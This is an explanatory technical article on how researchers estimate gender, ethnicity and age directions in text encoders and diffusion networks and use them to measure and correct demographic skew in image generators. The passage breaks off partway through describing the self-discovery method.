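# Finding gender, ethnicity and age directions in generative models from a few example words

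## Embeddings, directions and demographic skew

Text-to-image models produce pictures from a written description, called a prompt. When a prompt doesn't specify a person's gender, ethnicity or age, one group often appears far more than the others across many pictures. Gender, ethnicity and age are examples of protected attributes, which are characteristics where the law widely restricts unequal treatment or people commonly consider it unfair. One family of methods measures and corrects the imbalance using the numbers with which a model represents text. From a few example words, such as "woman" and "man", these methods estimate a direction in the space of those numbers along which gender varies. They then use the direction to test prompts and change the pictures.

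Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues applied this idea to single words in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), before today's image generators existed. They used differences such as the one between "he" and "she" as a gender direction, and removed that direction from words that should be neutral.

### One prompt, many nurses

Nurses are the standard example of demographic skew in image models. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) gave six freely downloadable models five wordings of the prompt "a portrait of a nurse", both plain and with adjectives such as "corporate" or "beautiful". They generated 100 images per model for each wording and labelled them by eye. All 3,000 nurses were women. In the United States, 87% of registered nurses are women, according to the labour statistics in *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026), so the models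 exaggerated a real majority.

Gupta and Brown's own count was quite different. They ran five neutral prompts, including "a photo of a nurse", on four versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open models, and found 35 to 42% men. Both studies tested Stable Diffusion XL. The hand count found no men in 500 images, while Gupta and Brown's software found 40% men in 100 images. Wording and image size may explain part of this difference. But Gupta and Brown used an attribute classifier, a separate model that labels faces by apparent gender, and it was trained mostly on real photographs. They checked 50 of its labels by hand and agreed with 48, but a random 50 images from twenty occupations would include only two or three nurses. The hand count therefore seems more reliable for nurses. The size of the disagreement is still concerning because most figures in this field come from classifiers.

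Image generators can also produce skewed demographics when the prompt names no occupation. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, asked two commercial systems for "a person, photorealistic", 400 times each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image produced 99% women and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 produced 64% men, again according to a classifier. Over four such prompts, the classifier labelled about 96% of the people white.

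### Vectors, similarity and projection

An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that a model uses to represent a word, a prompt or an image. An image generator's text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings. CLIP, the most widely used encoder, was trained on about 400 million image-text pairs to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. Its text embeddings typically contain 768 or 1,024 numbers, according to *Generative Models* (2026).

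In a two-dimensional example, each word is an arrow from the centre of a sheet of graph paper. Rightward means "more associated with women" and upward means "more medical". "Nurse" ends at (3, 4) and "surgeon" ends at (−3, 4). The attribute direction for gender is g = (1, 0), an arrow one square long that points right.

The dot product of two vectors multiplies their matching numbers and adds the results. For "nurse" and g it is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. It depends on length, so an arrow twice as long, at (6, 8), would give 6. Cosine similarity removes that dependence by dividing the dot product by both lengths. The arrow for "nurse" is 5 squares long, so its cosine similarity with g is 3 / (5 × 1) = 0.6, and the longer arrow also gets 0.6. This value is the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at a right angle and −1 if they are opposite.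 "Surgeon" gets −0.6. Cosine similarity can serve as an association score, which measures how strongly a prompt's embedding leans toward one group.

Projection gives the part of an arrow that lies along g, like a shadow on the horizontal axis. For "nurse" it is (3, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 4), which has no gender component. Bolukbasi and colleagues used this subtraction on words. Steering instead adds a multiple of the direction. Adding −6g to "nurse" moves it to (−3, 4), which is where "surgeon" sits on this sheet, because two numbers are too few to represent gender and also distinguish two medical jobs. With 768 numbers, a male nurse can be represented separately from a surgeon.

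A real encoder's axes are unlabeled, and the gender direction usually doesn't align with any of the 768, so researchers have to estimate it. The simplest method is to average the differences between paired examples. Moving along the estimated direction is not guaranteed to change gender and nothing else.

### How a diffusion model uses the prompt

Most current text-to-image systems are diffusion models or close relatives of them. In training, a program adds random noise to a captioned image, and a network learns to predict that noise from the noisy image, the noise level and the caption's embedding. Generation reverses this process, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes. The system encodes the prompt and starts from pure noise. In each round, the network uses the encoded prompt to help predict the noise, and the system removes some of it. Vandewiele and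 colleagues used 20 to 28 rounds. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then expands into pixels.

Different starting noise gives a different picture, so one prompt can yield pictures of many different people. Skew is therefore a property of a large set of images, and a single picture of a woman in scrubs is not evidence of it.

The prompt enters the network through cross-attention. The network computes a query vector for each patch of the unfinished image, and a key vector and a value vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt. It converts the dot products of the query and keys into weights that sum to one, then gives the patch the weighted average of the value vectors. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 process text and image in a joint attention step, with much the same effect. The weights can also serve as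 maps of where each word affects the image. *BiasMap* (2025) compares the map for a profession with the map for gender in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and reports an average overlap of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, a link that counting men and women in the finished images would not reveal.

Guidance strengthens the prompt's influence. The same network can denoise with the prompt or without it, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains, and the system combines the two predictions:

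guided prediction = prediction without prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

At w = 1, this is the prediction with the prompt. Larger values move the prediction further in the same direction. Vandewiele and colleagues set w to 8 for Stable Diffusion XL. The difference in brackets is a direction, recomputed at every round, and some correction methods add a similar term for an attribute.

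Researchers can look for a gender direction in the prompt's embedding, the attention layers, the network's other internal activations, the noise predictions, or the CLIP embedding of the finished picture. The prompt's embedding takes the least computation to work with, and there is evidence that it matters. *LightFair* (2025) reports that CLIP's embedding of a "Nurse" prompt lies closer to images of women and that of a "CEO" prompt closer to images of men. In its test of six occupations, however, the gap was larger after the denoising network had run.

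Two further findings suggest that the text encoder falls well short of fully explaining demographic skew. Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, replaced each word's embedding with an average over unrelated sentences that had the same word in the same position. This removed what the encoder had worked out about the prompt as a whole, yet the images were about as good and as faithful to the prompt as before. The image network evidently does much of the combining of words itself. The second finding comes from comparing two papers. According to Spingarn and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 use the same version of CLIP and the same version of T5, a larger language encoder. Stable Diffusion 3.5 keeps those encoders, yet in the hospital study it drew surgeons as men 92% of the time, while FLUX.1 did so 23% of the time.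 The models do not use their encoders in identical ways, but a shared association in the text encoders can hardly account for opposite results.

The encoders are also changing. FLUX.2 uses a large language model instead of CLIP, and *i1* (2026) reports better images with a newer T5-type encoder than with CLIP-style ones. A direction that works in CLIP may need to be tested again in other encoders.

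### Association, skew and judgement

The word "bias" has at least three meanings in this literature. It can mean an association inside the model, such as an embedding of "nurse" that leans toward "woman"; a skew in the output, measured as the gap between the mix of groups a model generates and a stated target; or a judgement that the skew is wrong. Smith, Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, criticize researchers for sometimes conflating the measured disparity with the moral goal. This confusion causes practical problems because each of the three can occur without the next.

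A model can associate a group with a trait without showing a matching skew in its outputs. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight language models on Chilean surnames. When asked to spread 100 points over levels of social status, seven of the eight gave significantly more high-status points to elite surnames than to common ones, and Gemini 3.6 Flash gave 62 more. The same models then scored applications that were identical except for the name. In five models, the scores for elite and common names were practically equal, within a tenth of a standard deviation, and the other three showed no consistent advantage for elite names. The study measured associations by questioning the models rather than by examining embeddings, and its outputs were scores rather than images.

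A skew is not necessarily wrong. A model that answers "a photo of a nun" with only women is 50 percentage points away from an even split, and nobody would want it corrected. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) defines bias in the usual way, as an attribute's share in the generated images minus its share in an "ideal" reference distribution. The choice of reference can change even the sign of the bias. Gupta and Brown's classifier labeled 65% of Stable Diffusion 1.5's nurses as women, which is 15 points too many against an even split and 22 points too few against the American nursing workforce. Both targets have defenders, and we cannot decide between them by measurement. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, therefore have the user declare a target distribution, and they claim only that one can check the images against it.

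Generated images can also be biased in ways that balancing the number of images per group would not fix. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) requested equal numbers of images for 14 racial, ethnic and national groups from 27 generators. On both of their main automated measures of attractiveness, white faces scored higher than Black and Nigerian ones for every generator. Bias in the scoring software explains only part of this, since on one of the measures the white–Black gap was 0.61 standard deviations among generated faces and 0.23 among photographs of real people. The study's hiring experiment did not test whether the racial gap itself harms anyone, but it did find that generated faces can affect real people. After seeing very attractive generated faces, participants advanced 72.5% of real candidates to an interview, compared with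 77.4% after seeing ordinary photographs.

Methods built on directions try to change a model's associations in the hope of changing a skew that someone has judged to be wrong. Separate evidence or arguments are needed to show that the method changes the associations, that this changes the skew, and that the skew is wrong.

### Four steps, and a decision outside them

Most of the methods share a simple scheme, though some leave out a step:

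1. Choose example words or prompts that stand for the groups of an attribute.
2. Compute a direction from their embeddings.
3. Score a new prompt against the direction, usually by cosine similarity.
4. Correct the output, for example by steering.

In *Embedding Arithmetic*, Sambandham and Schön (2026) take ten professions, compare the CLIP embedding of each with and without a word such as "male", and average the differences into a direction of length one. For each prompt, the system draws a gender or ethnic group at random from the target distribution and adds that group's direction to the prompt's embedding. Pictures for "nurse", which was not among the ten professions, switch to male at a strength of about 1.5. Those for "carpenter" switch to female at about 0.75, and beyond a strength of 3 the pictures stop looking like the profession. The method has no scoring step, so it corrects every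 prompt, whether or not the prompt needs it. Other systems add a gate, a test of whether each prompt needs correction.

A method described as "automatic" may automate any of the four steps. A language model can supply the example words, the direction is computed by arithmetic, a threshold on the score can trigger the correction, and a random draw can pick the group. None of these steps determines which attribute to correct, and methods vary considerably in how they handle that choice. In *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025), the researchers pick gender, ethnicity and age by hand for nurses, firefighters and chief executives. *Debias Anything* (2026) accepts any attribute that can be put into words, along with target proportions. Nizam and Davis use a language model to identify the demographic dimensions relevant to a prompt. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of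 Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) clusters the CLIP embeddings of generated images and evens out the clusters, without naming any attribute. Faces sorted into two clusters happened to split by gender, and pictures of pets tend to split by species.

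## How a direction is computed from a few example words

Nearly every method for finding an attribute direction starts with subtraction. "Woman" and "man" are both nouns, both refer to adults, and both appear in similar kinds of sentences. Subtracting one embedding from the other should cancel what they share and leave the part related to gender. The methods differ in which examples they subtract and how they combine the results. Some seemingly minor differences can completely change the resulting direction.

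### One pair, then several

The smallest possible example set is one pair. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted "he" from "she" and divided by the length of the result:

g = (she − he) / ‖she − he‖

The double bars stand for length. "Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker? Debiasing Word Embeddings" used embeddings of 300 numbers per word, which the program word2vec had learned from Google News articles. It used "she" and "he" rather than "woman" and "man" because "man" has other uses, as in "oh man" or "man the station". Projecting occupations onto this line put "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" at the "she" end and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" at the "he" end. The positions agreed moderately well with American crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is (a rank correlation of 0.51).

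Some pairs work better than others. Crowd workers supplied 100 words they considered gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and the researchers checked whether each was closer to the female or the male word in a pair. "Daughter" and "son" sorted 93% of the words correctly, "she" and "he" 92%, and "Mary" and "John" only 75%. "Female" and "male", which image researchers now tend to insert into prompts, sorted 84% correctly.

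Averaging over several pairs reduces the peculiarities of each. Here is an invented example with three coordinates, where the first stands for gender:

| Male word | Embedding | Female word | Embedding | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | (−1, 2, 0) | woman | (1, 2, 0.2) | (2, 0, 0.2) |
| father | (−0.8, 1, 1) | mother | (1.2, 1, 0.8) | (2, 0, −0.2) |

The second coordinate cancels within each pair. The third leaves small errors with opposite signs, which cancel in the average, (2, 0, 0). Dividing this average by its length gives the direction (1, 0, 0). The first pair alone would have given roughly (0.995, 0, 0.1), about six degrees off.

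For N pairs, with e(aᵢ) and e(bᵢ) as the embeddings of the two words in pair i, the general formula is:

v = (1/N) × Σ (e(aᵢ) − e(bᵢ)), and then g = v / ‖v‖

The noise in real embeddings never cancels exactly, but averaging N pairs shrinks it by a factor of about √N if it is independent from pair to pair. Averaging doesn't shrink an error that all the pairs share. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes such a case, in which a language model writes the example pairs for an age direction and makes most of the old people men.

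How the words are paired doesn't affect the result, because the average of the differences equals the average of the female words minus the average of the male words, here (1.1, 1.5, 0.5) − (−0.9, 1.5, 0.5). Pairing is still useful because it helps researchers pick words that match in everything except gender.

Subtraction also discards the midpoint between the two words. In the example, "man" and "woman" are centered on zero on the gender coordinate, while "father" and "mother" are centered on about 0.2. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a more extreme case in their real embedding, where "male" and "female" both fell on the female side of zero, with "female" further out. They speculated that writers mention "male" mostly when it is noteworthy, as in "male nurse". A direction therefore shows which way is more female, but not which point is neutral.

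A mathematical argument supports the plain average. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, look for one vector v that can be added to every example b to get its partner a. They measure the average squared error, E‖a − b − v‖², and prove that the mean difference minimizes it, just as the mean minimizes squared error for ordinary numbers. They also compared the mean difference with three alternatives on the language model Llama-7B-Chat. It had the highest accuracy on all seven behaviours they tried to steer. For refusing requests, it reached 90%, against 64 to 80% for the others.

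None of those seven behaviours was demographic, but the method is also standard for gender. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) calls the difference in means the prevailing method for language models, though it proposes an alternative. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compared directions computed from two halves of the data, and mean differences also agreed better than classifier weights did. However, the researchers had chosen the model layers to favour mean differences.

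The theorem only concerns distances between embeddings, and a vector that minimizes those distances need not have the best effect on a picture. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also points out that the best vector for moving one group onto another is not always the best for telling the groups apart. A classifier can give less weight to coordinates that vary a lot within each group, so its direction may differ from the direction of the line that joins the two averages. This matters because many systems use the same vector to score a prompt and then steer it.

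### The first principal component

For their main results, Bolukbasi and colleagues combined ten pairs with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the line along which a set of points spreads out the most. Their procedure has three steps:

1. For each set of matched words Dᵢ, such as {father, mother}, compute the mean μᵢ and subtract it from every word in the set.
2. Pool the results into one matrix, C = Σᵢ Σ (w − μᵢ)(w − μᵢ)ᵀ / |Dᵢ|, where the inner sum runs over the words w in Dᵢ and |Dᵢ| is their number.
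3. Take the direction along which C records the most spread. This is the first principal component. Taking the first k components gives an attribute subspace instead.

In the invented example, the mean of "man" and "woman" is (0, 2, 0.1), and subtracting it leaves (−1, 0, −0.1) and (1, 0, 0.1). Subtracting the parents' mean leaves (−1, 0, 0.1) and (1, 0, −0.1). The pooled spread is 2 along the first coordinate, 0 along the second and 0.02 along the third. The first component is therefore (1, 0, 0), the same answer as before, and it accounts for 99% of the spread.

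The researchers found that the differences between paired words, such as "grandmother" minus "grandfather" and "gal" minus "guy", are not parallel in practice. They say this is because the pairs carry different stereotypes, some words have extra meanings (one can "grandfather" a regulation), and word counts in any finite text are partly random. Even so, one component explained most of the variance in their ten differences, far more than the top component of ten random vectors did, so they treated gender as a single direction. The average absolute cosine similarity between that direction and 327 occupation words was 0.08.

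Their correction removed the gender direction from neutral words and also re-centred pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", so that a word like "babysit" would be equally close to both. They acknowledge that re-centring has the drawback of erasing the regulatory sense of "grandfather".

The result of PCA depends on which mean is subtracted. Some newer tools apply PCA directly to the list of differences, and standard PCA starts by subtracting that list's mean. For the differences (2, 0, 0.2) and (2, 0, −0.2), the mean is (2, 0, 0), which is the gender direction. Subtracting it leaves (0, 0, 0.2) and (0, 0, −0.2), so the first component is (0, 0, 1), which is only noise. Im and Li make the same point with an idealized case in which all the differences are identical, so they have no variance and the first component doesn't exist. In their experiments, both versions of PCA did worse than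 the mean difference on every behaviour.

A smaller problem with PCA is that the sign of its result is arbitrary, so the direction may point toward "man" or toward "woman". *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering language models, projects both groups onto the direction and flips it if the positive examples score lower. PCA is still common and is the default in the toolkit *Dialz* (2025). For two groups with a reasonable set of examples, the plain average seems the better choice because it is simpler, has a sign, and can't return a direction in which the group averages don't differ.

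### First names instead of gendered words

Matched pairs exist for gender because English happens to have "aunt" and "uncle". For ethnicity there is nothing comparable. Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, used first names instead. They worked with 300-number embeddings that the program GloVe had learned from Wikipedia, took ten common female names and ten common male ones, and subtracted the averages:

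g = (s − m) / ‖s − m‖

Here s is the average embedding of the female names and m is the average embedding of the male names. The difference between these averages can be computed even though a name like "Mary" has no opposite in the way that "she" has "he".

The dot product between this direction and one from gendered word pairs was 0.809. Both have length one, so this is also their cosine similarity, equivalent to an angle of 36 degrees. Two random directions in 300 dimensions would typically have a cosine within about 0.06 of zero, so the two estimates are clearly related, though not the same. Some of the difference may come from the names. The researchers tried to avoid ambiguous ones, but their female list includes "Victoria" and "Carolina", which are also places, and their male list includes "Scott" and "Jackson", which are also common surnames.

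They built directions for ethnicity and age in the same way. For ethnicity, they contrasted twelve European American names with twelve African American or twelve Hispanic names. Each list has eight men's names and four women's, so gender should largely cancel out. For age, they contrasted names popular in the early 1900s with names from the late 1900s and early 2000s.

Words such as "latino" and "hispanic" were close to the Hispanic direction, which suggests that it captures roughly what it should. But "drugs" and "illegal" were also close to it, because the method can't separate the group from what people write about the group. Both affect which words appear near a name in text.

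The researchers computed each direction from half of the names and used the other half to measure how strongly the groups differed in their association with pleasant and unpleasant words. Removing the direction cut this difference from 1.80 to 0.43 for African American names and from 1.46 to 0.48 for Hispanic names, but only from 0.92 to 0.70 for age. Names are apparently a weaker signal of age, which makes sense because "John" and "Elizabeth", both on the older list, never went out of use.

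Texts, like names, can replace word pairs. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) computes a race direction for language models from texts in African American Language and in White Mainstream English. The meaning of "race" differs somewhat depending on whether the examples reflect how people name their children or how they write.

### Attributes with more than two groups

One difference is enough to compare two groups, but three groups have three differences, one for each pair, and a single line generally can't represent the relative positions of all three.

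One solution is to replace pairs with tuples. Liang, Li and colleagues (2020) used triples such as (synagogue, church, mosque) and (rabbi, priest, imam) for religion in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*. As in the previous method, they subtracted each triple's mean, pooled the results and took the first few principal components. Three points around their own mean lie in a plane, so three groups need two components if the triples share the same plane. In general, d groups need up to d − 1 components.

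As printed, the formula in that paper subtracts the mean of each group, so all the Jewish terms have one mean removed and all the Christian terms another. This would remove the difference between the groups, which is what the method is meant to find. In the four-word example, subtracting the male average from the male words and the female average from the female words leaves mostly the contrast between parents and other adults, and the first component has a cosine of only 0.15 with gender. Implementations should subtract the mean of each tuple instead.

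The more common solution in image models is to compute one direction per group, measured from a neutral starting point. For gender, this can be confusing because the "male" and "female" directions need not be opposites. Suppose adding "male" to a neutral prompt moves its embedding by (−1, 0, 1.5) and adding "female" moves it by (1, 0, 1.5). The third coordinate might reflect that the prompt now states a gender at all. The two movements have a cosine of 0.38, so they point partly the same way, even though their difference is the pure gender vector (2, 0, 0). *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026), which studies search systems, avoids this confusion by computing separate vectors for male against female, male against neutral and female against neutral.

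Several directions together span an attribute subspace. Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *EquiSteer*, compute one vector per group inside the image generator and then turn the set into perpendicular unit vectors u₁, u₂ and so on. The procedure, called Gram–Schmidt, keeps the first vector, subtracts from the second its projection on the first, rescales what is left, and continues in this way. Removing the whole subspace from a vector x is then a matter of subtracting each projection:

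x′ = x − Σ (x · uⱼ) uⱼ

With the two movements above, this would remove the third coordinate along with the first, because the span of "male" and "female" contains more than the difference between them. That may be desirable if the aim is to remove every trace of a stated gender before adding a new one, as in EquiSteer, but it removes more than a gender direction.

### From single words to sentences

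Older embeddings assigned each word one fixed vector. Modern encoders compute a vector from the whole input, so "man" has no single embedding to subtract. An isolated word is also an unusual input for an encoder trained mostly on longer passages.

Liang and colleagues dealt with this early, in a study of BERT, a language encoder. They collected real sentences containing gendered words from five sources, including Wikipedia articles, film reviews, Reddit discussions and dialogue from *Friends*. In each sentence they swapped the gendered word for its counterpart, such as "his" for "her", and encoded both versions. The two versions are otherwise identical, so the difference between their embeddings should reflect the swap. The same word is used differently in different sentences, so combining many of them keeps the direction from depending on one context.

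The researchers judged the result with six association tests, which measure whether words for careers, mathematics or science lean toward men compared with words for family or the arts. A score of 0 means no lean. BERT's average absolute score was 0.354. Removing a gender subspace estimated from simple frames such as "This is a …" reduced it to 0.298, and removing one estimated from natural sentences reduced it to 0.256. When they instead corrected individual word vectors and averaged them into a sentence vector, the score rose to 0.861.

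That last comparison also changes how sentences are represented, by averaging word vectors, so it doesn't show that word-level directions are harmful in themselves. Natural sentences gave only a modest gain over simple frames. In tests with subsets of up to 13,750 Wikipedia sentences, results varied less from one selection to the next when the subsets were larger.

For an image generator, the natural sentence to use is a prompt. Researchers usually choose one simple template, such as "a photo of a …", and vary the profession.

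### Embedding Arithmetic in detail

Embedding Arithmetic, the method of Sambandham and Schön that adds a group's direction to every prompt, is a good test of how far this recipe goes in current image models. For each attribute A, such as "female", the direction is an average over K professions:

v(A) = (1/K) × Σ [e(prompt with A) − e(base prompt)]

The ten professions were interior designer, doctor, engineer, teacher, childcare worker, clergy, police officer, CEO, artist and mechanic. The researchers drew them at random from a list of 146 in US labour statistics. They computed 14 vectors and stored them in a lookup table: two for gender, four for race (white, Black, Asian and Indian) and eight for the combinations, such as "Black female". A correction can combine several of these vectors, each with its own strength α:

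new embedding = e(prompt) + Σ αᵢ v(Aᵢ)

The tests used FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. In FLUX, e is the pooled CLIP embedding, a vector of 768 numbers that summarizes the prompt. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, e combines the outputs of two CLIP encoders into a vector of 2,048 numbers. The method does not change T5, the other encoder in both models. T5 therefore still encodes the original words, which may help explain why a picture of a nurse still shows a nurse after steering.

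The vectors for "male" and "female" had a positive cosine similarity, as one would expect of directions that start from a neutral prompt. To test whether attributes add up, the researchers compared summed vectors, such as "Black" plus "female", with vectors computed directly from prompts containing both words, such as "Black female". The cosine was above 0.87 for all eight combinations, which means the angle between the vectors was less than 30 degrees. In generated images, the summed and direct vectors produced the intended group at rates within 3 percentage points of each other for most combinations, with "Indian female" as an exception.

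These vectors all resemble one another to some degree, which makes the cosine of 0.87 weaker evidence that addition works. A fairer baseline would be the cosine between the "Black female" vector and a wrong sum, such as "white" plus "female". The similar generation rates are stronger evidence.

The researchers next raised the strength, α, from 0 to 5 and measured a classifier's confidence that the person was the target gender, along with a concept coherence score. To compute the coherence score, they used three visual question-answering models to check whether the person was, say, a carpenter, and averaged the probabilities the models assigned to "yes". Gender confidence rose steadily with α, and coherence remained good as the carpenters and nurses changed gender.

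The main test used a fixed strength of 1.25 and 100 images for each of four professions. It measured diversity by entropy, which is 1 for an even split and 0 if everyone belongs to one group:

H = −Σ p log p, with the logarithm taken to the base of the number of groups

Entropy falls slowly at first as the split between groups becomes less even. For two groups, an entropy of 0.95 corresponds to a split of about 37 to 63, and 0.5 corresponds to 11 to 89. Each cell below gives gender entropy followed by race entropy.

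| Model and profession | No correction | Gender vectors | Combined gender and race vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX: firefighter | 0.50 / 0.17 | 1.00 / 0.08 | 0.99 / 0.82 |
| FLUX: mechanic | 0.08 / 0.08 | 1.00 / 0.22 | 0.99 / 0.93 |
| FLUX: flight attendant | 0.41 / 0.18 | 0.99 / 0.22 | 0.99 / 0.79 |
| FLUX: nurse | 0.00 / 0.21 | 0.95 / 0.23 | 0.68 / 0.80 |
| SD 3.5: firefighter | 0.10 / 0.47 | 0.99 / 0.36 | 0.99 / 0.91 |
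| SD 3.5: mechanic | 0.00 / 0.14 | 0.99 / 0.07 | 0.99 / 0.96 |
| SD 3.5: flight attendant | 0.00 / 0.38 | 0.39 / 0.37 | 0.53 / 0.94 |
| SD 3.5: nurse | 0.00 / 0.16 | 0.81 / 0.16 | 0.85 / 0.98 |

These are large changes for such a simple operation, and the coherence score never dropped by more than 0.08. Two older methods that also need no training, DebiasVL and Concept Algebra, did worse overall. On FLUX, DebiasVL left the nurses at a gender entropy of 0.00, and Concept Algebra made the flight attendants less balanced than before. However, Sambandham and Schön had to rebuild both methods for newer models, which may explain some of the weaker results.

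"Mechanic" is one of the four professions in the table and also one of the ten used to compute the vectors, although the table is meant to show that the vectors work on professions outside those ten. Only the other three test generalization, and they include all the weak results. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, for example, the gender vectors left flight attendants at 0.39, a split of about 8 to 92.

A separate experiment varied the number of source professions. With "mechanic" as the only source, 96% of carpenters were still male, and with "childcare worker" as the only source, 85% of flight attendants were still one gender. Four varied professions were enough to stabilize the gender split, but the researchers chose ten because that kept the pictures most faithful to the profession.

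The researchers state three main limits. The method shifts one summary vector for the whole picture, so it would probably give everyone in a group the same demographics. It also bypasses T5, so it can't assign different genders to two people in one scene. Finally, the measurements depend on a classifier that often labelled Hispanic and Middle Eastern faces as Indian in the researchers' checks, so they dropped both groups from the study. They also restricted gender to two categories because they knew of no detector for others.

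When pictures show several people, Embedding Arithmetic can balance the whole set while making each picture less diverse. Sambandham and Schön (2026) tested this in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* by generating pictures of two to four people in 30 occupations, with 4,500 images per method and model. On FLUX, Embedding Arithmetic cut racial imbalance across the whole set from 0.75 to 0.08, on a scale where 0 is perfect balance. But diversity within each picture fell from 0.52 to 0.29 on an entropy scale. The totals were balanced because one picture showed only Black women and another only Asian men. A score for how well the picture fits the prompt also fell from 0.32 to 0.24, although it barely changed on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

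### What "a direction for gender" claims

Saying that a model has a direction for gender, ethnicity or age can mean several things, which need different evidence. The weakest meaning is that the average embedding of one set of words differs from that of another. This is true of almost any two sets, so the formula would also return a unit vector for ten fruits and ten kinds of furniture.

A dominant principal component is only slightly better evidence. When Dev and Phillips replaced one word in each gendered pair with a random word, giving pairs such as "chair" and "woman", one component still stood out clearly, though less than with proper pairs. The component may partly reflect what gendered words have in common, as well as the contrast between male and female.

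The results for Embedding Arithmetic support only locally the claim that the same step changes gender whatever the starting prompt. If gender followed a curved path through the embedding space, a short step along a straight line would still work, because a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight. The turning points for carpenters and nurses, at 0.75 and 1.5, are both within the range where the pictures stay coherent, and above 3 the pictures lose coherence. The researchers built the method on portraits of single people, and the results were worse for groups.

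Even the researchers' description, "locally linear", goes slightly beyond their measurements. They showed that a classifier's confidence rises steadily with α, which would also happen along a gentle curve that didn't turn back. This does establish that more strength gives more of the attribute up to a limit, which is what a user of the method needs to know. The difference between carpenters and nurses may have nothing to do with curvature, since a prompt that starts further toward one gender would need a longer step even in a perfectly straight space.

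In CLIP, a single direction does not contain everything the model represents about gender. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a simple linear classifier to recognize gender from CLIP embeddings of face photographs, and it was 94.7% accurate. After they removed the single most informative direction, a newly trained classifier still reached 92.9%. Accuracy fell to 67.7% after they removed five directions and to 59.3% after they removed ten, where guessing would give 50%. They found these directions with classifiers and worked on images, so the numbers can't be applied directly to text prompts.

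Steering can still work when many directions carry information about gender, because adding one vector only has to push the generator far enough to draw a man. Removing gender information from a model requires dealing with all of those directions, so a direction that is good enough for steering may be inadequate for removal.

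## Finding directions inside the image generator

Embedding Arithmetic changes the prompt's embedding but not the image network. But when the same prompt produces a man in one picture and a woman in the next, only the starting noise differs. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* that the person's gender must come out of that noise as the network processes it. Changing the embedding can shift the odds of each gender, but a direction inside the network acts closer to the point where the network determines what a particular person looks like.

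The image network also has its own associations. *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (2026) cites earlier work that found gender bias in the cross-attention layers regardless of the text. It also reports that correcting both the text encoder and the network left less imbalance than correcting either alone. In *FairFlow*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest that the bias arises because training rewards a network for reproducing the most common kinds of images, so the majority group can become the default even if the text embedding is neutral.

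### The bottleneck layer

Versions of Stable Diffusion up to and including SDXL remove noise with a network called a U-Net. It shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it, and the middle layer is called the bottleneck. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels enters the U-Net as a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers each. At the bottleneck, the grid is 8 by 8, but each cell has 1,280 numbers, for a total of 81,920. Researchers call the space of these numbers h-space. Each cell covers a large part of the picture, so h-space suits broad features such as a smile. Shortcuts called skip connections carry finer detail past the bottleneck.

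Mingi Kwon, Jaeseok Jeong and Youngjung Uh discovered that adding a vector in h-space changes a picture in a meaningful way, and that the same vector works on different pictures. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) gives their editing rule. Each denoising step combines two terms: P, an estimate of the finished picture, and D, which points back toward the current noisy one. Kwon and colleagues changed the bottleneck's activation h only in the first term:

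next image = √ᾱ × P(h + Δh) + D(h)

Here ᾱ is fixed for each step and controls the balance between picture and noise. According to *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023), this asymmetry strengthens an edit but isn't necessary. The methods below change both terms, which is simpler.

Finding a direction for a chosen attribute was harder. Researchers had to either train a classifier on labelled pictures or search for directions without labels and then look at what each one did.

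### Learning the missing word from pictures

Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, avoided both by having the generator produce its own training pictures. Their method, usually called self-discovery, appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2024 and became a standard baseline. For the concept "female", it works like this:

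1. Generate 1,000 images from a prompt that states the attribute, such as "a photo of a woman".
2. Pair them with a prompt that leaves it out, "a photo of a person".
3. Freeze the generator's weights and start with a random vector c of 81,920 numbers.
4. Pick an image and a noise level, and add random noise ε to the image.
5. Let the network predict the noise from the noisy image and the neutral prompt, with c added at the bottleneck.
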